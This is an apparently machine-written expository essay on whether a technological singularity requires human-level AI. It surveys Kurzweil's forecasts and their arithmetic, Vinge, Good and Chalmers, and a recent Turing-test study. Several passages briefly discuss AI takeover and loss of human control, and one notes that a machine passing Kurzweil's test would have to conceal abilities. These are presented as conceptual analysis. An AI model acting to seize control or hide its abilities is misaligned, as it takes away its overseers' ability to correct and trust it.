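# Does the singularity require human-level AI?

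## What a singularity is, and what human-level, general and conscious AI mean

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for unaided humans to follow or control. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, but they disagree about how capable that AI must be. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea, holds that AI must first match humans in all abilities, including emotional intelligence, and that the singularity will come some years later. On a rival view, AI that still trails humans in important ways, and that may not be conscious, could set off runaway progress or take control of events.

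The term "singularity" entered this subject without any mention of AI. In 1958, the year after the mathematician John von Neumann died, his friend Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased one of their conversations in a single sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. They had discussed the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The metaphor comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero.

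Eliot (2020), in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*, interprets the remark as being about computers reaching and perhaps passing human intelligence, which is not in Ulam's text. However, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), whose essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* brought the term into wider use, thought von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

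### Three meanings of the word

By 2007, people were using "singularity" to mean several different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the future of AI, sorted these ideas into three schools of thought in a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group he founded. He gave each school a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The accelerating-change school, where he put Kurzweil, holds that new technology helps people develop more technology, so change speeds up. People who expect about as much change as they have already seen will therefore expect too little. The school's strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive. A singularity in this sense doesn't require any particular kind of AI, because AI is just one product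 of accelerating change.

The event-horizon school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, which hides whatever lies beyond it. Humans have been the cleverest things on the planet for about a hundred thousand years, and the school holds that once technology produces something cleverer, the future will become stranger than most science fiction. The strong version of the claim is that the future becomes wholly unpredictable, just as you could not know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move unless you played chess as well as it did. A singularity in this sense requires an intelligence greater than any human's, but that could be a person with a computer wired into their brain rather than an AI.

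The intelligence-explosion school describes a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, and technology that produces better intelligence closes the loop, so each round makes the next one easier. On the strong claim, every improvement triggers an average of more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits stop it. As Yudkowsky stated it, this sense of "singularity" requires minds smarter than the smartest living humans, whether artificial or enhanced. Much of the later argument is about whether something less than that could close the loop.

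The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 is denying both that the future is unpredictable after AI reaches that level and that progress would change pace once faster minds took it over.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sorts uses of the term differently, by how much they claim. In the loosest use, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strictest, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose human-level AIs design computer chips, run on the chips they design, and double the speed of those chips after every two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes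 one year, then six months, then three. The total time in years is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years.

Chalmers uses "singularity" in a middle sense, to mean an intelligence explosion in which each generation of machines builds a more intelligent one. This doesn't require anything to become infinite, which, as he says, physics forbids.

### Human-level, general and narrow AI

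Human-level AI matches humans across the whole range of intellectual work, but definitions differ on which humans it must match. Chalmers requires at least the intelligence of an average person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several other standards. One, common in surveys of experts, requires a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A far stricter one requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills.

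The choice matters here because a machine could equal the typical person in most jobs and still be of little use for designing better AI, which very few people can do.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and rejects "human-level" as a basis for theory. People's abilities vary with their culture, schooling and tools, so the comparison has no fixed reference point. People are also not especially general, since they are good mostly at tasks their surroundings have prepared them for. This is a fair objection to using "human-level" in a proof. It matters less in ordinary argument, where people can use a word like "tall" without an exact threshold, provided they say whom they are comparing against.

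*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the standard for AGI concrete by comparing AI with a well-educated adult. It uses a long-established theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory, vision and speed, each worth a tenth of the total score. The AI takes the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people.

This scheme includes the emotional side that Kurzweil insists on, but only as a set of skills. Reading an emotion from a face counts as vision, and working out what someone else believes or wants counts as reasoning. Whether the machine feels anything does not affect its score.

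"General" and "narrow" describe an AI's breadth. General AI can learn and do almost any intellectual task, while narrow AI handles only one kind. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, as another name for human-level AI. This is often harmless, but breadth and skill don't always go together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that rates the two separately. Its lowest skill level, "emerging", requires only that a system equal or slightly beat an unskilled human, so an AI could be general without being very good. A very capable system can also be very narrow, as *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes and chess programs show.

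The boundary between narrow and general is also blurry. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to having only two categories and proposed five degrees of generality. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* argues that the textbook definition of narrow AI, intelligence confined to one task or domain, no longer works for classifying actual systems. A language model works in the single domain of language, but that domain covers much of what people do. The book instead proposes counting how often humans must step in to adapt a system to new circumstances, so that a system needing a hundred interventions is narrower than one needing ten.

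Human-level AI is different from human-like AI. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes thinking as well as humans do from thinking the way humans do. A machine might reach human level by very different means, or be modelled on human thinking and still fall well short of that level.

Superintelligence is an intellect that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. Chalmers suggests it would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Some definitions add other traits. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for instance, mentions that a superintelligence could set its own goals. This is a form of independence, which a system might have without being especially intelligent.

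### Intelligence and consciousness

A conscious system has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from two other things that are often called consciousness. One is having information available for reasoning, report and action, which AI systems may already have to some degree. The other is self-consciousness, an awareness of oneself as the one having the experience. Even if a machine modelled itself in detail and talked about itself fluently, that would not settle whether it felt anything.

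Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, especially pleasure and suffering. Many authors use the word loosely to mean consciousness, though the two need not coincide. In an account summarised by Chandaria and colleagues, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that a conscious system suffers only if it also has states that feel bad, experiences them as its own, and cannot step back and see them as mere representations.

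Intelligence is a matter of what a system can do. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour that helps a system reach its goals, a description that leaves out feelings. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a small program that solves calculus problems. It gets the answers right, probably more often than most people would, yet hardly anyone supposes that it has experiences. The example shows that competence and experience are different ideas, and that finding one in a machine does not settle whether the other is present. Because the program's ability is narrow, the example cannot show that a fully general mind could exist without experience.

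Consciousness and general intelligence may still be linked in nature. The animals people most confidently consider conscious, such as mammals and birds, are also among the most flexible and adaptable. Chandaria and colleagues suspect a connection, because some features that theories associate with consciousness, like monitoring one's own thinking, would also help with general problem-solving. They call this part of their work speculative and contested.

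Chalmers sets consciousness aside in arguments about the singularity by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. Systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. *Learning to Play* (2026) warns that some researchers use "strong AI" to mean general AI, while others use it to mean machines that have experiences. People can therefore seem to disagree about strong AI when they are only using the term differently.

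### Three ways to be some steps behind

Saying that an AI is "some steps behind" humans suggests that intelligence has one dimension. Müller reports a criticism that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both seem to assume this without discussing it at any length. If intelligence has many dimensions, sub-human AI can be at least three different things.

An AI might be slightly worse than people at everything, but fast, and very numerous because software is easy to copy. Eliot points out that a human-level AI could spread around the globe in a way no human mind can. An AI slightly below that level could do the same. Chalmers notes that in 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff was already discussing a population explosion of artificial researchers.

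Speed and numbers have limits, though. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. An AI just short of human level is far more capable than a dog, but a weaker form of the worry still applies. A million such AIs could achieve a great deal when progress comes from accumulating modest contributions, but adding more of them may not help when it depends on an idea that none of them can have.

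An AI might instead be much worse than people at most things and very good at a few that matter. Hendrycks and colleagues call this uneven profile "jagged". They gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, a total score of 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

They also list strategically important types of AI, some of which they say can arrive before human-level AI. These include an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, one that can run a sophisticated cyber campaign against critical infrastructure, and one that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research without human input. This last ability amounts to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest component, so a gap such as missing memory could undermine great strengths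 elsewhere. How much it undermines them depends on whether the job needs the missing part.

An AI might also be poor overall and still have power because people gave it authority. Müller says automated systems already produce decisions such as refusing credit, denying bail and allocating a donor organ. He describes an applicant-screening system at Amazon that discriminated against women, presumably because the company had done so in its past hiring. He thinks the trouble with such systems is their bias combined with people's excessive trust in them.

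That system was not close to human level. It was also very far from a takeover, in which AI systems gain control over events that humans cannot win back. Amazon dropped the system in early 2017. Over-trusted AI would be dangerous on a larger scale only if people could no longer stop using it.

### What can cause a singularity, and what deserves the name

The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that an intelligence explosion will lead to the singularity, a fundamental break in human history after which our fate depends largely on how we deal with artificial agents. This description separates cause from effect, so one can ask whether something else might produce the same break. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as two names for a rapid rise to superintelligence,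 which makes the cause part of the definition.

The choice of definition changes which events count as a singularity. If an AI with uneven abilities, bad at most human work, started the feedback loop and the loop ran all the way to superintelligence, both Chalmers and Thorstad would count that as a singularity. If many mediocre systems took irreversible control and nothing smarter ever followed, human affairs as we know them would be over, which is close to what Ulam described, but no intelligence explosion would have happened. Eliot reports that some people count the arrival of human-level AI as the singularity in itself, while others think an AI clearly below that level could start an explosion and pass the human level almost at once.

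The sentence "there can be no singularity without human-level AI" can mean two things. It can be a prediction that weaker machines will not produce runaway progress or a takeover, in which case evidence about machines, research and institutions is relevant. It can also be a choice about words, that whatever weaker machines produce should be called something else. Experiments can't settle that choice, because it depends on which part of the event people mean by "singularity": the speed, the unpredictability, the loss of control, or the presence of a mind greater than ours.

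## Kurzweil's view that human-level AI comes first and the singularity later

Ray Kurzweil's claim that the singularity needs human-level AI is partly a prediction and partly a definition. He predicts that machines will match human intelligence by 2029. He defines the singularity as a vast expansion of human intelligence as people merge with those machines, which he expects around 2045. He bases both dates on the law of accelerating returns, his theory of why technology speeds up.

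### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out the theory in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The theory starts with a feedback loop in which each stage of technology supplies the tools for building the next. For example, engineers use computers to design better computers, which let them design the following generation sooner. If the speed of improvement is proportional to how good the tools already are, technology improves exponentially, which means its capability multiplies by a constant factor in each period instead of growing by a constant amount.

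In a second loop, people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper and more useful, and this spending speeds up the first loop. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth.

Kurzweil thinks overall exponential growth continues because inventors switch to a new method when the old one nears its limits. This is his answer to the usual objection that exponential growth runs out, as it did when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He accepts that this happens to any single method, whose progress follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then leveling off. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, with three-dimensional circuits taking over from flat chips.

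His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines use five technologies: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The speed that $1,000 would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year when he wrote.

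The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V, so dW/dt = C₁C₂W

The solution is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which grows exponentially and independently. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V, so its growth rate, C₁C₂N, also rises exponentially, which produces the double exponential.

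(The solution printed in the essay is slightly wrong. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which grows faster than an exponential but more slowly than a double exponential. Solving the equations directly does give what he wanted.)

The curve he fits to the twentieth-century data has the right form:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This comes to one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and about 2.5 billion per second for 2000. Extending the curve, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of the human race around 2049.

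Kurzweil applies the law far beyond computing. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which cells, DNA, brains and toolmaking each arrived faster than the stage before. He holds that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. After a century, progress would be about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and the century's total progress would equal about 15,000 years at the starting rate. Kurzweil's own estimate is around 20,000 years, and he thinks the doubling is speeding up.

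The case is much stronger for computing than for technology in general. Anyone can check what a machine cost and how fast it ran, but a count of "paradigm shifts" depends on who decides what counts as a shift. Even in computing, the record shows only that a new method arrived in time four times. Kurzweil gives reasons to expect a fifth, but the model doesn't guarantee one.

### The calculation behind 2045

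In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used this growth to predict when the singularity would occur. He first estimated how much computing a brain does by taking a region that researchers could already imitate and scaling up to the whole brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina's image processing. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, which suggests around 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) calculations per second for the whole brain. Work on hearing leads to a similar figure, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum suggests 10¹⁵. To be cautious, Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶, which is meant to cover everything a brain can do, including emotional intelligence. Copying a particular person's mind might take 10¹⁹.

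With the world's population rounded up to ten billion, all human brains together perform 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil compares this with the new computing power people will buy each year, assuming they spend a trillion dollars on it.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | $10¹² |
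| New calculations per second each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | about equal | a billion times as much |

The early-2030s column uses Kurzweil's lower estimate of the computing capacity added each year. Specialised chips and idle computers on the internet could raise that figure a thousandfold, to 10²⁹ calculations per second.

On these figures, by the early 2030s people will be adding as much machine computation each year as all living human brains provide. Kurzweil also expects machines to use their computation better, because they share skills, remember accurately and always run at full capacity. But he says this will not be the singularity, because it will not yet have profoundly expanded human intelligence. He dates the singularity to the mid-2040s, when he expects each year's new machines to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

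*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a step-by-step reconstruction by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, finds no clear reason for Kurzweil's choice of a billion. The figure might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should surely have happened. But a doubling of the world's thinking capacity in the early 2030s seems disruptive too. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with the total stock of brains, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

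The first criticism is more serious, because the gap between human-level AI and the singularity depends partly on the threshold Kurzweil chose for the singularity. If he had chosen machine intelligence equal to that of all human brains combined, the singularity would follow human-level AI by perhaps two or three years instead of sixteen.

The pace is also a problem. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 is a billionfold gain, or about 30 doublings, which would have to happen every five or six months to fit between 2031 and 2045. In questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil says the price-performance of information technology doubles about every year. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the early 2060s. To reach that level by 2045, he needs either the higher starting estimate or a continued shortening of the doubling time, and probably some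 of both.

Kurzweil argues that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity hardly matter. If the brain needs a thousand times more computing than he thinks, the singularity would come about eight years later, and even a billionfold underestimate would delay it by only about twenty-one years. This is a fair point about exponential growth, but the short delays again depend on the doublings continuing to get faster.

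### Why matching humans is only the first step

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that computing hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, which also requires the right software. His standard for human level is broad and includes musical and artistic ability, creativity, moving through the physical world, and "understanding and responding appropriately to emotion." A machine that excelled at engineering but could not deal with people would not meet it.

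In 2005 Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to come from studying the brain. Brain scanners were improving exponentially, so he thought scientists would have working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. Engineers could then use the brain's methods in machines. He expected affordable hardware around 2020 and the software about a decade later, so he predicted human-level AI for the end of the 2020s.

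AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil shows knowledge of the brain is growing quickly but doesn't measure how much knowledge the task requires. His argument therefore doesn't show that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

Kurzweil thinks a machine that reaches human level will necessarily go beyond it. A computer can pass a skill to billions of others at once, while a person who learns French cannot copy that knowledge into someone else's head. A machine with human-level understanding would also have a computer's speed and memory, which would already make it more than human.

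In the 2005 questions and answers, Kurzweil describes machines matching human intelligence and then far surpassing it. Asked whether that is the singularity, he replies, "No, that's just the precursor." He says machines will then have access to their own design and improve it in ever shorter cycles. In his view, the singularity comes when technical progress is so fast that people without enhancements can't follow it.

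This middle stage is an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense, though Kurzweil spreads it over more than a decade. In most accounts, machines improve themselves while people watch or lose control, but Kurzweil thinks people will join in. He expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect brains to computers, and the artificial part of each mind to keep growing, doing most of the thinking by the 2030s. In his view, the intelligence that multiplies is therefore still human. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* quotes him predicting an AI that passes a valid Turing test in 2029 and the singularity, when humans multiply their own intelligence, in 2045.

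### What he has kept and changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates. His 2029 date for human-level AI had long looked too optimistic. A 2018 survey of AI experts pointed to around 2060. By May 2022, however, forecasters on the website Metaculus agreed with his date, and their forecasts later moved to as early as 2026. Kurzweil remarks that this put him among the slower forecasters.

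In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil defined the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it ruptured human history. In 2024 he defined it as the merger itself, in which people connect their brains to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud and so expand their intelligence and consciousness. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), a review of the book, notes that many other futurists use the word for the moment when AI can improve and reproduce without human guidance.

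Kurzweil now predicts a smaller expansion of intelligence than he did in 2005. His 2005 calculation implies a billionfold gain for each person if people share the new computing power equally, and he also wrote then of intelligence multiplied "trillions-fold" in the longer run. In 2024 he speaks of minds growing many millions-fold by 2045. Such minds would still be far beyond what an unaided person could follow, so the change doesn't affect the argument much.

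His account of how machines become intelligent has changed more. In 2005 he thought the key was to understand the brain's methods. In the 2024 book he credits recent progress to neural networks, which learn patterns from data, and says one of their advantages is that they can solve problems nobody understands. He still sees them as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought. But if engineers can build capable AI without first understanding the brain, they have less reason to expect its abilities to arrive together or in the same proportions as a human's.

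The book also reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. This supports Kurzweil's basic claim that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but it is well short of yearly doubling, which would have produced a gain of around 260,000 times over eighteen years. The actual doubling time works out at about sixteen months, which is the figure Kurzweil now uses.

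So the doubling time fell from three years to one over the twentieth century but has not kept falling. At sixteen months per doubling, the billionfold gain between the two columns of the table would take forty years rather than fourteen. This weakens the case for 2045 based on hardware prices, though Kurzweil's calculation leaves out improvements in software, which could bring the date forward again. It is much weaker evidence about whether human-level AI must come first.

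In 2026, when other people were claiming that the singularity had already begun, press reports said Kurzweil still held to his earlier dates. *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), a profile by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, quotes him on connecting the cortex to the cloud, which it dates to the early 2030s, and on the singularity, which he expects in 2045. The profile doesn't say when he made these remarks. In September, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, on the Hungarian site itmania.hu, reported that he still expected human-level AI by about 2029 and thought that merging with AI could increase human intelligence a millionfold.

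### The Turing test as the measure of human level

Kurzweil uses the Turing test to judge when a machine has reached human level. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange text messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing left most of the details open, so versions of the test vary greatly in difficulty.

Kurzweil's version of the Turing test comes from a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who predicted that no computer would pass the test by 2029. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), they staked $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

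Kurzweil (2002) published the full rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. They call for three human judges, three other humans and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A session includes at least three trials. The humans must not have any computer assistance, and all the candidates may invent life stories.

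To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three human candidates. A machine that judges accept as human but find slightly odd could therefore still fail.

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil says these rules make the test much harder than other interpretations do. To pass a valid test, a machine would need human-level language and common sense. It would also have to conceal some of its abilities, since instantly solving any mathematics problem would give it away. He expects that a machine able to pass will be far better than the best humans in most fields.

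A machine passes Kurzweil's test only when its weakest human-like ability has caught up, however strong its other abilities are. By his account, then, there should be a period in which machines outperform the best people at most intellectual work but still count as below human level. Such machines might be able to do a great deal of research before he would say that AI had reached human level.

The bet is still open, and the final session is due in 2029. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil rejected the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which had passed a different version of the test, and expected a long run of dubious claims before a real success. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on Metaculus whether an AI would pass under the bet's rules before 2030. The 525 people who answered gave it a combined 85% chance.

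AI has already passed an easier version of the Turing test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. In each game, an interrogator chatted by text with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

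The results depended heavily on the instructions. Some models received instructions to play a shy 19-year-old who knew internet culture, used slang, wrote very short messages and did not pretend to know much. With this persona, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56% with the same persona, which is about chance. When the models received only the instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa.

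For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Interrogators took it for the human 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, at 21%. Some chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. Interrogators still identified the real person in most games with either system, so random guessing cannot explain the result for GPT-4.5.

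The study is good evidence that AI can pass as a person in a brief chat with a stranger, but its test falls well short of Kurzweil's standard. His judges get two hours with each candidate, while the study's interrogators had five minutes to divide between two candidates. Jones and Bergen suggest that AI might find it harder to pass longer tests or fool expert judges.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed social and emotional qualities in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. That conclusion fits Kurzweil's insistence on emotional intelligence, at least as behaviour. Whether such a machine would also be conscious is a separate question, which he has debated with the computer scientist David Gelernter. The conclusion fits his theory of progress less well, because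 a machine can be excellent at designing chips or training other machines without being able to pass for a shy teenager. The persona also helped partly by hiding what the model knew.

### Does the mechanism need human-level AI?

Human-level AI is not part of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Better tools help people make better tools, and Kurzweil says this has been happening since the first sharp edges, fire and the wheel. His 2001 example is computer-aided design, in which quite unintelligent software speeds up the making of the next computers. This process ran for thousands of years without any AI, and then for decades with AI far below human level.

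The equations show the same thing, because they have terms for computing power, knowledge and spending but none for the human brain. Kurzweil adds the figure for the brain afterwards to mark a point on the curve, and nothing in the model changes when the curve crosses it. His requirement that machines match people before the singularity can happen must therefore come from what he means by "singularity", not from this mechanism. He uses the word for a multiplication of human intelligence that people achieve by merging with machines at least as capable as themselves.

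Kurzweil replies that the loop has so far run through human minds. People choose which problem to work on, understand the results and decide what to build. In the 2005 questions and answers, he says that biological intelligence is essentially fixed in capacity. Better tools can make people more productive, but sooner or later people will be the slowest part of the process. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that progress can clearly outrun the thinking of unenhanced humans. Someone or something other than unenhanced humans would have to produce progress that fast. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than those of today, who use their ability to become more intelligent still.

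This is a good reply, but accepting it means correcting the model. The equations let knowledge grow in step with computing power forever, with no limit set by the supply of human thinking. If human thinking is a bottleneck, growth should eventually level off unless machines take over that thinking. The later stages of acceleration would then require human-level AI, even though the earlier stages did not.

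He could also say that the merger depends on very capable AI. In the 2024 book, superhuman AI helps people engineer the links between brains and computers. Artificial layers of the neocortex would also add little to a person's thinking unless they could do the sort of work the natural ones do. This makes human-level AI a practical requirement for his kind of singularity, but leaves open whether other kinds of runaway progress need it.

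Even the reply about bottlenecks supports less than Kurzweil claims. It shows only that machines must be able to replace people wherever people would hold up improvements in technology. That probably requires judgement about which ideas are promising, and perhaps some skill at working with others. It is hard to see why it would require musical talent, graceful movement or the ability to comfort a friend, though his definition of human-level AI may include all three.

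## The argument that runaway progress needs a machine that matches its makers

The idea that human thinking limits progress doesn't depend on Kurzweil's trend lines. Decades earlier, the statistician I. J. Good used a similar idea without growth curves. He argued that once a machine is better than people at designing machines, it can take over the designing. This is the best argument that an intelligence explosion has to wait for human-level AI, though it supports a narrower requirement than Kurzweil's.

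### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people had to make. In the version Vinge quotes, Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

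Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at all intellectual activities, but his argument relies on only one of them, designing machines. The argument would work just as well for a machine that was excellent at design but very bad at writing poetry.

Chalmers explains why a machine that is a better designer than people could improve on itself. If people built the machine and it is a better designer than they are, it can design something more intelligent than anything they could have designed, including the machine itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

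Good's argument also needs two assumptions that do not follow from his definition. People must be able to build a machine that surpasses them, and a machine that is better at designing machines must produce machines that are similarly better at it. Chalmers discusses a parody that illustrates both. In his reply to critics, he recalls a teacher in a Berkeley audience who proposed a "teaching explosion". Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a teacher who surpassed all others could train even better teachers, and so on. Chalmers answers that people may not be able to train such a teacher in the first place, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching.

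Even if the argument works, it shows only that an ultraintelligent machine would be enough to cause an explosion, not that one is necessary. In an earlier essay, Good came closer to claiming that such a machine is necessary.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. One with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but giving it the potential of a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to that cost. People would educate this machine, teach it how they had built it, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to then develop "explosively", meaning faster than any science ever had. He guessed this would happen in 1978.

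Good also considered the possibility that machines would never get that far, and might have only a little intelligence and an enormous memory. He thought they would still transform research and trade, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, although most of their work would seem uninspired beside that of gifted people. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of explosive progress would be specially bred human geniuses. He didn't expect such machines to start an explosion, but he didn't explain why large numbers of them couldn't do so by working on AI design.

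In the abstract of his 1965 paper, Good predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry and that people would probably build it in their own image. His argument doesn't depend on this prediction. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use, since other machines would design them.

### Vinge and superhuman intelligence

Vinge made superhuman intelligence the defining feature of the singularity. He saw four ways to reach it:

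- People could build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman mind.
- Links between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human brain.

In 1993 he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

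Vinge expected a dramatic change by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each possibility in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to simulate outcomes much faster than people can would bring a change as great as the one that separated humans from other animals.

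Vinge thought that without superhuman intelligence, people would get "a glut of technical riches" that they never properly absorbed. He also described how progress might stop. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants suggested that single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed. If so, computers at the time could be as much as ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would have very powerful machines and might see the period as a golden age, but progress would end. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted a similar future.

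In this scenario, progress stops because machines can't take over design. Vinge also says that nothing would ever "wake up", but that is a separate failure. If a machine could design the next generation of hardware without waking up, hardware could keep improving.

Vinge's four routes also show that superhuman intelligence doesn't have to come from human-level AI, since people supply part of the intelligence in the second and third. He called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it was probably much easier than building an AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. Even in 1993, he thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He also thought people using the internet as a combined human and machine tool might reach the singularity first.

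The computers in such a partnership could be far below human level on their own, so Vinge requires something more intelligent than a human, but not a human-level AI.

### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers turned Good's argument into a series of explicit steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument then has three premises:

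1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

If all three are true, superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries. Each premise assumes that nothing prevents people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban, or a machine that doesn't want to build its own replacement could prevent them from doing so. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is deliberate prevention or a lack of will.

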